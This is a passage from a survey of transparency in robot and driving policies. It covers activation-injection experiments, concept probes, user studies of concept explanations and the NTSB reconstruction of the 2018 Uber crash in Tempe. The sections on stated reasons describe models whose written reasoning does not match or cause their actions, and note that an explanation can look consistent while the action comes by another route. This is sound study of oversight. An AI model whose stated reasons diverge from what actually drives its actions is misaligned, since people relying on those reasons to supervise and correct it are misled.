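| OpenVLA-OFT | 95.4 | 80.1 | 7.3 |
| X-VLA | 95.2 | 50.6 | 80.4 |
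| SmolVLA | 67.3 | 67.2 | 66.4 |
| GR00T N1.5 | 83.9 | 80.0 | 82.6 |

Averaging removes the differences between approaching an object, handling it and finishing, and π0.5 evidently depends on these differences. The averaged SAEs for π0.5 still reproduced over 95% of the variation, so the numerical fit again did not reveal the problem.

Engineers can avoid most of this damage by adding only the change that an edit makes to the SAE's reconstruction, h′ = h + (ĥ after the edit − ĥ before it), so the policy keeps whatever the SAE failed to capture. But that leftover part then influences the action without being tied to any named concept, like the residual channel in a concept bottleneck model.

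Even what sparse autoencoders (SAEs) capture is hard to label one feature at a time. Grant and colleagues trained more than 520 SAEs and found features for 79 named concepts. Switching off a single feature had no effect in 28% to 92% of the concept-task pairs they tried, depending on the policy, which suggests that several features carry the same concept.

### Replaying one task in the scene of another

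A policy that reliably put a can of soup into a basket put it on the floor instead after someone moved the basket five centimetres. This failure prompted the main experiment by Grant and colleagues, who wanted to know whether such policies represent a task ("put the soup in the basket") or a movement to a fixed place. Their study covers six policies and more than 420,000 task attempts, nearly all in simulation.

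The researchers recorded a policy's activations during a successful run of task A. They then started task B in its own scene and overwrote the activations at every time step with the recorded ones. In π0.5, they replaced the vectors for all 50 movements in the last two layers of the action expert. If those vectors represented a task, the robot should look for a suitable object in the new scene. If they represented a movement, it should repeat the old path. The researchers compared the arm's movements with those of ordinary runs of A and B to decide which had happened, and left out runs that matched both almost equally well.

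| Policy | Episodes | Followed task A (%) | Completed task B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 1,968 | 99.6 | 2.6 |
| X-VLA | 3,150 | 99.8 | 0.0 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 1,079 | 96.4 | 5.0 |
| GR00T N1.5 | 270 | 57.0 | 0.0 |
| SmolVLA | 720 | 52.1 | 0.0 |

Leaving out near-ties makes a large difference for some policies. When near-ties are included, X-VLA falls to 39.5% and OpenVLA-OFT to 77.9%, while π0.5 stays at 99.6%. In SmolVLA, injection always prevented task B but produced task A's movements only about half the time. The sixth policy, ACT, takes no instructions, and injection at the chosen point didn't affect it, so it provides no evidence either way.

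Grant and colleagues repeated the test with π0.5 on a UR10e, an industrial arm that they had trained on seven tabletop tasks. When they injected activations recorded during block stacking, the arm stacked blocks in all 26 trials, although the instruction was to put a soft toy in a bowl. When they swapped the recording and the instruction, the arm reached for the toy first in all 26 trials, and 18 of them counted as the toy task. In the other eight, it failed to grasp the toy and turned to something else. Without injection, the arm never did the task it had not been instructed to do, and random activations of the same size made it do so once in 48 trials. The researchers then moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres from where it had been during recording. In all 50 trials, the arm went to the recorded position, where it closed on empty air or picked up the wrong block if one was there.

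The 50 out of 50 result follows almost directly from the method. Only a short output step comes after the last two layers, so once the recorded vectors are injected there, the new image can hardly influence the movement. In simulation, injecting the vectors and reusing the random noise from the recording reproduced the recorded movement exactly. The researchers did both on the real arm too, so it was in effect playing back a recording. Without injection, the same policy reached for the moved object.

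The experiment therefore shows that the last layers of π0.5 contain a movement to particular coordinates rather than a goal that the robot could pursue in any scene. It doesn't show that the policy ignores objects' positions in normal use. Tests that move the objects are better evidence on that question. Grant and colleagues cite the LIBERO-PRO benchmark, on which π0.5 succeeded in 92% to 98% of attempts with objects in their usual places and 8% to 38% with the objects moved.

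Another result in the same paper is the best evidence that engineers can find and edit a concept after training. Grant and colleagues replaced the instruction with meaningless filler words, and π0.5 completed the intended task in only 12 of 150 attempts. They then computed the average difference between the backbone's activations with the true instruction and with the filler, and added this direction at one early layer. The robot completed the intended task in 113 of 150 attempts, compared with 139 with the real instruction and 6 with a random direction of the same size. Some form of this edit worked on four of the five policies that take instructions. But the direction came from runs of the same task in the same scene, so nobody yet knows whether it would work in a new kitchen or against a conflicting instruction.

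### Readable facts that don't govern the action

Grant and colleagues also trained probes on the policies' activations. One of these simple classifiers identified the category of instruction, such as correct, empty or negated, from π0.5's activations with 99.3% accuracy. But the arm's behaviour didn't reflect the negation. When the instruction was *not* to do a task, π0.5 did it anyway in 29 of 30 attempts.

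The camera image often makes the instruction unnecessary. Without any instruction, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 96% of attempts in one group of simulated tasks, but only 12% in another group, where all ten tasks start from the same scene. Training on the first kind of task does little to make a policy use the instruction, even though the policy's activations contain it.

Grant and colleagues go further, interpreting the probes as evidence that grounding is intact and that the failure arises later, in the part of the network that generates movements. The probes don't quite support this, because the very accurate ones identified the instruction or the task, not the position of an object. A probe for physical state in π0.5's action expert explained less than half of the variation. Huang and colleagues, whom the paper cites, attribute similar failures to changes in the part of the network that processes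 images. Researchers could settle this by probing for the basket's position in the attempts where the arm misses it. If the probe finds the right position, the fault lies later in the network.

A fact can be easy to read out of a network without determining what the robot does, which matters for transparency.

Robots with explicit concepts can have the same gap. In a mixed design such as ECoMEM, with its learned Reader, the policy may follow the images when they contradict the records. ConceptTree's decision tree can't do that, but the arm carries out its choice with a trained skill such as move(bread, plate), and the tree doesn't control how that skill finds the bread. If the skill has learned to reach for the place where the bread usually lay, the robot can miss the bread even when its list of facts is perfect. With the explicit design, engineers can at least see where the robot stops relying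 on named facts, a point they would have to search for in an end-to-end policy.

### Robots that write down their reasons

Some newer policies put part of their processing into words, which people can read without a probe. DeepThinkVLA generates a short text about the scene and the next step before every ten time steps of movement. For the instruction "turn on the stove", the text includes the stove, its rough position in the image, the knob and the need to turn it. The policy then computes its actions as a = π(r, x), where r is this text and x is the image. This makes it a mixed design with free text in place of a concept list.

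Developers present such text as a way for people to check and correct the robot. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (Trinh, Azam and colleagues, 2026) reports that in an early test, success on the hardest tasks rose from 32% to 80% when the text was rewritten using people's feedback.

*When Reasoning Helps Action* (Karnik, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested DeepThinkVLA by replacing only the text it generates. Over the same 100 simulated episodes, the robot succeeded 86 times with its own text, 89 with correct text, 90 with gibberish and 91 with no text. It also succeeded 91 times when the stated action was reversed, for example from "grasp" to "release". All these differences could be due to chance.

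Each kind of text replacement changed the gripper command in roughly a fifth to a quarter of cases, but not in the direction the words suggested. Karnik and colleagues also compared the policy's stated intentions to grasp or release with the gripper's next movement. The gripper moved as stated in 9.0% of cases, moved the opposite way in 14.9% and barely moved in the rest. Some of the cases without movement may be harmless, since the text can correctly describe a later grasp while the arm is still on its way to a cup. The opposite movements are harder to explain this way. When the text described a release, the gripper closed almost three times as often as it opened.

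Making the policy's stated reasons more accurate didn't improve task success either. Karnik and colleagues trained a separate model to estimate, as the policy generates its text, whether the finished text will be correct, and used those estimates to adjust the policy's choice of words. The share of correct statements about whether the robot was holding something rose from 69.3% to 90.2%, but task success over 1,509 episodes barely changed, from 78.9% to 78.3%.

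Trinh and colleagues studied the same policy and found that its text can matter a lot. They used ten tasks that all start from the same scene, so the image doesn't show which task the robot should do. They changed object names in the instruction, the text or both, and ran 600 episodes for each combination.

| Instruction | Text before acting | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The policy's own | 97.3 |
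| Correct | The policy's own, with object names swapped | 76.5 |
| Wrong object | Generated from the wrong instruction | 11.5 |
| Wrong object | Generated from the correct instruction | 59.3 |

In the last row, the text is the only input that names the right object, and it raised success by 48 points over the row above, with gains on all ten tasks. Before running this test, Trinh and colleagues had predicted that the correct text would bring success to within 5 to 15 points of normal, but the gap was 38 points. The text therefore influences what the robot does, but so does the instruction.

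The two studies are mostly consistent. In three other groups of tasks, where the scene reveals more of the goal, swapping object names in the text lowered the score of Trinh and colleagues' robot by only 3 to 6 points. DeepThinkVLA seems to use its text to choose which object to act on when the image doesn't make this clear, and to rely on the image for the rest, including whether the gripper is holding anything. OpenVLA-OFT used its instructions in much the same way. The choice of tasks may not fully explain the difference between the studies, because Karnik and colleagues saw no drop when they changed object names. However, their edits and test scenes also differed from those of Trinh and colleagues.

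So a person supervising the robot may well be able to redirect the arm by correcting "cup" to "bowl" in the text, but probably not by correcting "holding the cup" to "not holding the cup".

### Reasons in driving models

Some driving models also generate a reason, such as "slow down for the pedestrian in the crosswalk", before they output a path for the next few seconds. Researchers disagree about how much these reasons matter, partly because they measure it differently.

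Karnik and colleagues found that Alpamayo 1.5, a driving model from NVIDIA, drives differently when its stated reasons are corrected. In one scene, the car was about to turn left at a yellow arrow, but the model's stated reason was that the light for going straight was green. With a corrected reason, the car slowed to a stop, and the average distance between its planned path and the human driver's fell from 8.8 to 2.0 metres. When the researchers steered the model toward correct reasons in simulated drives, the number of statements it made about braking more than doubled, and the total reduction in speed after those statements nearly tripled.

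The effect on safety is less certain. Collisions fell from 15.3% to 10.7% on the 300 hardest clips, but only from 16.2% to 15.3% on all 888, and that smaller drop could be chance. The researchers chose the hard clips because the unsteered model did badly on them, so a second run might look better by luck alone. But a comparison method that generated four reasons and used the best one left collisions on those clips at 15.3%, which helps rule out that explanation.

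*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) reached a more sceptical conclusion about four models, including Alpamayo 1.5. The researchers deleted the reason, replaced it with filler, reversed its decision, or substituted a decision from another scene. Any change of wording can shift the path slightly, so they also paraphrased each reason without changing its meaning and subtracted the effect of the paraphrase. For example, if reversing the decision moved the path by 1.5 metres and the paraphrase moved it by 0.5 metres, the effect of meaning would be 1 metre. Changes of meaning had small effects compared with blanking the cameras, and the researchers describe the link between reasons and driving as weak.

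Blanking the cameras removes nearly all the information the model uses, so the effect of a sentence that makes a car brake in time could still look minor by comparison. The findings of Karnik and colleagues and of Manalu and colleagues are therefore compatible. Alpamayo's reasons can change what the car does, but they account for only a small part of how its path depends on the scene.

Manalu and colleagues also tested whether the stated reasons were real causes. If a model's reason mentioned a stopped truck, they erased the truck and its shadow from the camera images and ran the model again. A faithful model should drop the truck from its reason and change its path if the truck had caused the manoeuvre. This tests grounding and faithful use together, and developers of explicit scene graphs could run it too.

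Comparing a model's stated reasons with its actions can be misleading unless the reasons are also changed to test their effect. In *VLADriveBench*, by Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), the reasons given by a model called ORION matched its driving best, but changing them showed that they didn't cause it. Alpamayo 1.5's reasons matched its driving less well but had a strong causal effect on it, whose size depended on how visually prominent the relevant part of the scene was. A likely explanation for ORION's result is that its path planner, as Manalu and colleagues describe it, works from a special internal vector rather than from the text itself.

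Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, give a general reason why a match isn't enough. They call reasoning functional if it improves the robot's performance, and faithful if it reflects the process that produced the action. If the action comes from the stated reasoning, then the scene, each step of the reasoning and the action must be consistent with one another. But consistency doesn't prove that the reasoning is faithful, because a policy can produce a fully consistent explanation while computing the action by a separate route.

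They also tested Alpamayo on 200 driving scenes before and after a training stage that rewards better driving. The later version often planned better paths even where its reasons had stayed the same or got worse. Training on results alone evidently doesn't ensure that a model's reasons stay accurate, just as training on final answers doesn't ensure that a neurosymbolic predictor learns the right concepts.

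They address this by rewarding consistency during training, using a second model, Pinocchio, to check whether each step follows from the scene and the previous step. This raised their faithfulness score by 4% over an existing method that rewards agreement between reasons and actions, and by 18% over training on path error alone. The score measures consistency, so by their own argument it can't prove that the reasons cause the driving. A test with edited images is more persuasive. When rare situations, such as a fallen tree across the lane, were added to the scenes, the policy was 1.6 times as responsive as a leading model. This shows that the policy uses the images better, but testing whether the improvement depends on the written reasons would still require changing those reasons and checking whether the driving changes.

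## Studies of people using concept explanations

Experiments on readable models often don't include the people meant to read them. A program usually corrected concept bottleneck models by looking up the true concept values, and the researchers who corrected the microwave robot already knew the right skill. Someone supervising a robot in a kitchen has neither the true values nor the researchers' knowledge, and may overlook a wrong concept, change a correct one, or never look at the concepts.

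A readable state therefore makes a robot more transparent only if it helps people predict what the robot will do, correct it, or distrust it when it is wrong. Researchers need to measure distrust carefully because more trust is not always better. Mazzola, Ali and colleagues (2025) argue in *Toward an Interaction-Centered Approach to Robot Trustworthiness* that people's trust should match a robot's actual skills, and that over-trust can be a safety risk.

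### Sparrows and suspicious emails

The largest test of this kind used image and text classifiers, not robots. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) analysed the answers of 705 people who each classified ten items. In the first study, 363 people judged whether emails were fraudulent. In the second, 342 people judged whether photographs showed a Le Conte's sparrow or a Savannah sparrow.

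A concept bottleneck model gave advice based on six concepts, such as "time pressure" for emails and "striped chest" for birds. The researchers chose the items so that the model was right on eight of every ten. Participants got one of four levels of support and did not learn whether their answers were correct. The table gives their accuracy in percent.

| Support | Emails | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76 | 73 |
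| The model's label only | 81 | 79 |
| Label and concepts | 83 | 82 |
| Label and editable concepts | 83 | 83 |

People given concepts did better than unaided people on both tasks, and slightly better than the model alone (80%). But the three supported groups did not differ significantly from one another on either task. With birds, people given the label and concepts did significantly better than unaided people, while those given only the label did not. This doesn't show that the concepts caused the improvement, because the three-point difference between the label-only group and the group that also got concepts could easily be chance.

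The best evidence that concepts help people distrust a model comes from the emails the model misclassified. People who saw only the model's wrong label classified 55% of these emails correctly, while people who also saw the concepts classified 68% correctly. Someone who reads that the model detected "time pressure" in a relaxed message has a reason to doubt its label. However, the difference was only just statistically significant, and the group that saw the same information but could edit the concepts had a smaller, non-significant advantage.

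In the bird task, the concepts seem to have helped mainly by making people more likely to accept correct advice. When the model was right, people's accuracy was 74% without support, 85% with the label, 90% with concepts and 89% with editable concepts. When the model was wrong, the groups did not differ significantly.

Bogani and colleagues excluded 38% of the people they recruited for the bird study, mostly for failing attention checks. Two thirds of those who failed were in the unaided group. If the people who remained in that group were unusually attentive, the study may understate the benefit of the model's support.

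### What people did with editable concepts

Participants could click on a concept to switch it on or off, and the model then updated its label. They were more likely to change wrongly detected concepts than correct ones, but they left most of the errors in place. With birds, they changed 33% of the wrongly detected concepts and 5% of the correct ones. With emails, the figures were 22% and 9%.

Editing the concepts could help the bird model more than the email model. When Bogani and colleagues gave the bird model the true values of all six concepts, its accuracy on the test pictures rose from 81.4% to 100%. The email model improved only from 92.3% to about 93%, so most of its mistakes came from how it combined the concepts, which correcting their values couldn't fix. Email concepts were also harder to judge. Two of the researchers labelled the items independently and agreed on 90% of the bird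 concepts but only 74% of the email concepts.

About a third of the people who could edit concepts never did (31 of 87 in the email task and 30 of 86 in the bird task). When the researchers excluded them, the accuracy of the group with editable concepts in the bird task rose from 83% to 86%, significantly above the label-only group's 79%. Their conclusion that interaction is better than unexplained advice is based largely on this comparison.

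The comparison has a self-selection problem. People who edit concepts may be more careful than those who don't, and the researchers had no way to remove equally careless people from the label-only group. The averages imply that those who never edited got about 77% of the birds right, compared with 82% for the group that saw the same concepts but couldn't edit them, so those who never edited may well have paid less attention.

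Bogani and colleagues acknowledge the problem but doubt that it fully explains the result, because the same exclusion did not produce a comparable improvement with emails. This argument is less convincing in light of their supplementary tables, which show an improvement with emails too, though a smaller one than with birds. With emails, the exclusion raised the editing group's odds of a correct answer from 1.65 to 2.04 times those of unaided people, and with birds from 1.98 to 2.69 times.

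Participants also chose when to edit the concepts. They classified 88% of birds correctly when they had changed at least one concept and 79% when they had not, but they may have made changes for the pictures in which the features were easiest to make out. Comparing all participants by their originally assigned groups avoids both problems. Those assigned editable concepts classified 83% correctly and those assigned fixed concepts 82%, so the study doesn't show that editing itself helps.

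Overall trust in the model did not differ significantly between the supported groups. But people who actually edited concepts gave lower ratings than the label-only group to one statement, that the system could do the task better than a novice. This may be a sensible reaction to finding mistakes. In an exploratory analysis of the bird study, people who could see but not edit the concepts tended to reject correct labels more often when more of the concepts were wrong. People who could edit the concepts did not show this tendency. This evidence is weak because no picture had more than two wrong concepts.

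### Skin doctors and Blackjack players

*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) reports two earlier studies that gave people more freedom to explore the model. In the first, 12 doctors, consultants and trainees with expertise in dermatology each diagnosed ten skin images, which showed either malignant melanoma or a harmless growth. The model used 22 concepts, such as "plaque" and "scale". In the second, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played Blackjack with a model that suggested moves. Its concepts included the player's total and the dealer's first card.

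Each concept had a slider that people could set anywhere between absent and present. Seven of the 12 practitioners used the sliders, as did 23 of the 52 Blackjack players who had them. Many of their adjustments were experiments to see how the suggestion would change. Clear attempts to correct an error made up 48 of the practitioners' 93 adjustments and 83 of the players' 243.

People's changes usually made the concept values more accurate, but the model's final answers mostly stayed as accurate as before or got worse, except with a Blackjack model that the researchers had deliberately made less accurate. Furby and colleagues suggest that people and models rely on different concepts. A person may correct a feature that matters to a dermatologist but has little weight in the model. Partial corrections can also make an answer worse, as in the simulated experiments with birds.

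78.3% of the practitioners' diagnoses were correct, and the model diagnosed 70% of the images correctly. The practitioners agreed with its first suggestion 77.5% of the time. These figures imply that they agreed with roughly half of its wrong suggestions. Some of that may be over-trust, but nobody diagnosed the images without the model, so we don't know how many of the same mistakes they would have made alone.

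Furby and colleagues argue that using the sliders helped the practitioners trust the model appropriately. The practitioners agreed with the model 82% of the time on images where they changed nothing, well above its accuracy. On images where they changed a concept, they agreed with the model's first suggestion 66% of the time, close to its accuracy. But they presumably used the sliders when they already doubted the model, so the lower agreement may have led to the editing as much as resulted from it.

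In the Blackjack study, players agreed with the model on 87% of moves when they changed concepts with the sliders and 77% when they didn't, but changing concepts didn't significantly improve their play. Furby and colleagues take this as a sign of over-trust. Just displaying the concepts did improve players' accuracy, from 84.6% to 91.0% when the model was accurate and from 78.1% to 81.4% when it was not.

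Bogani and colleagues criticize several parts of the design. Each group had only 13 players, Blackjack is not a typical use for these models, and sliders are a confusing way to edit a fact that is either true or false. It is unclear, for example, what someone means by setting "the dealer's card is a ten" to 0.6. The practitioners all had editable concepts, so that study can't separate the effects of getting advice, seeing concepts and changing them. The Blackjack study had no unaided group either. Players did play their first game without the model, with 74.4% accuracy, but later games also benefited from practice.

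### How many concepts people can check

Both studies limited how much participants had to read at once. Bogani and colleagues used only six concepts, and Furby and colleagues put theirs in a scrollable list. They were following an earlier result from *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022), in which 125 people looked at photographs of scenes and ticked the concepts they could find. Participants then used scores computed from their ticks to guess which of four labels a model had given the picture.

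| Explanation | Concepts found (%) | Model's label guessed (%) | Median time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7 | 64.8 | 17.4 |
| 16 concepts | 61.0 | 63.2 | 27.5 |
| 32 concepts | 56.8 | 63.6 | 46.2 |
| Ten example pictures for each label | – | 60.0 | 11.6 |

People overlooked more concepts as the list grew, and longer lists didn't help them predict the model's output. Example pictures without named concepts worked almost as well and took less time. When participants could choose the length of the explanation, 82% chose 8, 16 or 32 concepts and only 6% chose 64. Concept-based bird classifiers usually use 112 concepts, and a robot's map of a building can contain thousands of facts.

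These figures don't set a fixed limit for robots. A person who wants to know why an arm pushed a cup doesn't have to go through a list of every object in the kitchen. They can look at the few comparisons in a decision tree that led to that choice, or check a map for the contents of one cupboard. But searching for an unknown error is closer to the task that Ramaswamy and colleagues set, because any entry could be wrong.

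### A robot that opens medicine bottles

*A tale of two explanations* (Edmonds, Gao and colleagues, 2019) compared several ways of explaining the same behaviour in a two-armed Baxter robot that had learned to open medicine bottles with safety caps. A symbolic planner learned which sequences of named actions, such as grasp, push and twist, could open a bottle. A neural network predicted the next action from the forces on the gripper. Combining the two worked significantly better than using either alone.

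The researchers then divided 150 people into five groups. Everyone watched one successful and one failed attempt. One group saw only the video, and the others also got an explanation:

- The symbolic group saw the planner's named actions as the robot performed them.
- The force group saw a picture of the gripper that turned red where the pressure was high.
- The combined group saw both displays.
- The text group read a short summary at the end, for instance that the key actions were pushing and twisting the cap.

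Participants rated from 0 to 100 how far they trusted the robot to open a bottle. They then watched a new attempt without any explanation and repeatedly predicted the next action from eight options. Edmonds and colleagues report these averages:

| Explanation | Trust (0–100) | Actions predicted correctly (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.7 | 48.1 |
| Text summary | 70.1 | 59.3 |
| Forces | 75.7 | 54.1 |
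| Symbolic | 81.9 | 64.1 |
| Symbolic and forces | 82.6 | 64.4 |

The symbolic display improved people's predictions by 16 points, and adding force information made almost no difference. But the robot needed that information, especially for a cap that it had to pinch in the right places. The information that best helped people understand the robot was therefore not always the most useful for the task.

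The text summary improved predictions but not trust ratings. The symbolic display raised trust ratings by ten points, although every group was judging the same robot. Edmonds and colleagues treat both accurate prediction and high ratings as forms of trust, but correct predictions are better evidence of transparency. A higher rating would be an improvement only if people had previously underestimated the robot, and the study doesn't compare the ratings with the robot's success rate.

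This result supports displaying named actions more than displaying named perceptions, because the symbolic display showed what the robot was doing but not the objects or properties it had detected. The display also used much the same action names that participants later had to choose from, which probably gave the group that saw it an advantage. The robot was the same for everyone, so the study compares displays rather than a robot that uses explicit concepts with an end-to-end one.

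Another study suggests that a single trust rating can be misleading. Rosenthal and Carter (2020), in *Impact of explanation on trust of a novel mobile robot*, measured trust indirectly by giving people a second task while they supervised a robot. The effect of an explanation on trust faded over repeated trials, but participants' survey answers did not reflect how their trust had changed.

### Recent studies with robots

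Showing people a small, relevant part of a robot's state helped them guide it in two studies from 2026. In *What Is My Robot Thinking?* (Belsare, Karimi and colleagues, 2026), 25 people shared control of an assistive robot that tried to infer their goal. They made fewer corrective movements when the robot indicated which goal it had inferred. Showing the probabilities of all the possible goals did not consistently improve coordination or trust.

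Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, used named features to help people teach robots. Suppose a person shows a robot arm how to carry coffee across a table. The cup stays upright in every demonstration, but its distance from a laptop varies a lot, either because the person doesn't care about the laptop or because they were concentrating on the cup. A program detects the unusually high variation, and the robot tells the person it is uncertain about the distance to the laptop and asks for new demonstrations. With a real Franka arm, people gave more informative demonstrations after such a message than after no guidance or after watching the robot's behaviour. This is good evidence that naming a feature can help people correct a robot, although the designers first had to include laptop distance among the features.

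Studies of failure explanations are closer to what an investigator needs, but some measure which explanations people prefer. In *Scene Graph-Guided Proactive Replanning for Failure-Resilient Embodied Agent* (2025), 15 people compared explanations that GPT-4o had written from different kinds of input. They preferred those based on changes in a scene graph to those based on captions, detected objects or image features. But the researchers had told them the true cause of each failure and used only cases in which every method had detected it. Their preferences therefore don't show which explanations would help someone find the cause of a failure.

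Two other studies compared explanations within one kind of system, and neither included an end-to-end policy. *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (2025) asked 33 people which explanations they found useful from a robot with explicit beliefs and goals. *HiBRIDGE* (2026) had people predict a robot's decisions using explanations from two versions of a probabilistic model.

In the nearest thing to a direct comparison, Paleja, Chang and colleagues (2024) had 50 people play a cooking game in which they made soup with a computer-controlled partner (*Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems*). Some partners used a decision tree, which some participants could read and edit between rounds, while others used a neural network. Teams improved more with an editable tree than with a tree they couldn't edit, but teams with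 the neural network scored higher. All the teams did worse than a simple hand-written strategy for sharing the work.

In this study, making decisions readable reduced performance, and editing recovered only part of the loss. The game supplied the partners with named facts, such as what each player was holding and which pots were full, so they did not have to recognize objects from pixels. The study therefore compares readable and unreadable decisions but does not test perception.

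### The missing experiment

None of these studies compares people given a robot with explicit perception to people given one with an end-to-end policy, and there appears to be no published experiment that does. The claim that named concepts make robot perception more transparent to people therefore has not been tested directly.

Such a test would need both kinds of robot, doing the same household tasks with similar success rates. Half of the people supervising each robot would see only its instruction and a video. This is close to how researchers diagnose end-to-end policies now. *Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) describes replaying the logs and videos of every failed trial and looking for the earliest error that led to the failure.

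The other half would also see information from inside the robot. For the explicit robot, this would be its list of named facts. For the end-to-end policy, it could come from a method such as MIND, which Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) describe in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*. MIND links sparse autoencoder features to the robot's position, movement and surroundings, and tracks how these features change before a failure. Researchers could then compare all four groups to separate the effect of the display from differences between the robots.

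Participants would predict the robot's next action, decide whether to stop it, and name the cause of any failure. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) offers a partial template. It randomly assigned 70 people to groups with and without explanations and tested whether they could identify why an agent in a game had failed. For robots, the researchers could plant faults whose causes they know:

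| Planted fault | The explicit robot's record | Best response |
|---|---|---|
| The detector misjudges a cup at the table's edge | near_edge is false | Set near_edge to true |
| A box hides the cup | No entry for the cup | Stop the robot and add the cup |
| The grasping skill reaches too far to the left | Every entry is correct | Leave the record alone and repair the skill |
| A wet tablecloth slides under the cup | No entry for the tablecloth | Report that the vocabulary lacks the cause |

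The set should also include successful runs, since otherwise people who stop the robot every time would appear to have good judgement. Detecting a rise from 70% to 80% in correctly named causes would take roughly 290 answers per group, or about 30 people watching ten videos each if all the answers were independent. Answers from the same person tend to be similar, so 60 people per group would be safer. The main analysis should count everyone in their assigned group, including people who never open the record.

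The last two faults matter most for a fair comparison, because the record could make people worse at finding them. Someone who trusts the list may keep searching it for a wrong entry and miss the cloth sliding, which someone with only the video would notice.

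## Crash investigations of automated vehicles

Crash investigators already do a task close to the one participants in the missing experiment would do. They did not build the vehicle, and they have to work out afterward what went wrong from whatever it recorded. Self-driving cars also come in both designs. Some store named objects with predicted paths, while others rely largely on networks trained end to end.

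### A woman crossing the road in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo test car running Uber's self-driving system hit and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A human operator was behind the wheel. The most detailed technical account is the *Vehicle Automation Report* by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

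Uber's software combined data from lidar (which measures distance with laser light), radar and cameras. It labeled each detected object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other". Most labels came with a goal. For example, the software assumed that a vehicle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane. It predicted the object's path from this goal and the object's earlier positions, and changed the car's plan if the car's path would cross the predicted one.

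The investigators used Uber's data to reconstruct how the software had classified the woman.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
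| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane and directly in its way |

Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions. A single position doesn't show which way something is moving, so the predicted path usually went back to "stationary". When a label lasted long enough for the software to build a new history, as at 3.9 and 2.5 seconds, the goal attached to that label made the prediction wrong. The software assumed that vehicles and bicycles follow their lane, so it predicted that the woman would travel along the left lane when she was walking across it.

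At 1.5 seconds, the software planned to steer around her on the right. She was walking from left to right, so this would have taken the car toward where she was heading.

The software did not predict a collision until 1.2 seconds before impact. By a rough calculation from the recorded speeds, the car was then 22 metres away and needed 27 metres to stop at the hardest braking Uber allowed. Uber had also programmed the system to delay braking for one second in such emergencies, because a false alarm could otherwise cause a violent manoeuvre. After that second, the system could brake hard only if this would still prevent the collision. It no longer would, so 0.2 seconds before impact the system sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown.

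Uber's designers also assigned no goal to pedestrians outside a crosswalk, so the software did not assume that someone might cross in the middle of a block. It could still predict a crossing from a person's speed and direction, but only while it kept labelling that person a pedestrian. NTSB's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), lists the missing goal among the reasons for the wrong predictions. The missing goal probably had little direct effect in this crash, because the software never labelled the woman a pedestrian.

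The agency named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. The operator was streaming a video on a phone and looked up about one second before impact. An attentive person would have had two to four seconds to respond. The agency also criticized Uber's safety procedures and its decision to switch off Volvo's emergency braking while Uber's system was driving.

### How the labels helped and harmed

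The labels show that the car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact and that the failure came afterwards, in classification and path prediction, so the system needed better software rules. She becomes visible on the car's video only about two seconds before impact. Someone with just the video and the car's speed might therefore have concluded that the sensors detected her too late and needed to be improved.

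Uber changed those rules so that an object kept its history when its label changed, and the software could assign the goal of crossing the road to a pedestrian away from a crosswalk. Uber also removed the one-second delay. When Uber ran the crash data through a September 2018 version, the software labelled the woman a pedestrian when she was about 88 metres away, 4.5 seconds before the original impact. It started braking more than 4 seconds before impact, early enough to prevent the crash.

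This simulation doesn't show that the new history rule would have saved her. The September version contained other changes, and it labelled her correctly from early on, so the simulation may not have tested the rule on the changing labels that caused the original failure. A more informative test would have fed the old labels into the new prediction rules.

The labels that helped investigators find the fault had also helped cause the crash. Uber's vocabulary included the right label, but the system depended too much on choosing that label and keeping it. When the label changed, the system in effect created a new object, which is the kind of failure that anchoring is meant to prevent. A program that ignored labels and extended a line through the woman's last few positions would probably have predicted that she was about to enter the car's lane.

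This argues more strongly against Uber's rules than against named categories in general. Volvo's standard emergency braking system also has to detect pedestrians and cyclists. In Volvo's simulation of the crash, which assumed perfect sensors, the system avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

The record also contains no adequate explanation of why the label kept changing. In one passage of its final report, the NTSB writes that the system never classified her as a pedestrian because she was crossing away from a crosswalk. Elsewhere it writes that the system could identify such pedestrians but gave them no goal. Her location therefore explains the missing goal better than the missing label. The NTSB's other explanation is that identifying objects is hard for any automated system. Neither explains why the label switched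 several times between "vehicle" and "other" in about a second. To find out, someone would have had to study the classifier itself, much as researchers study end-to-end policies.

Investigators also depended on Uber for the labels. They checked Uber's data on the car's movements against Volvo's separate recorders, and the two matched. But Volvo's driver-assistance system was off, so it recorded nothing that could confirm what Uber's software had detected.

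### The Cruise taxi that moved off again

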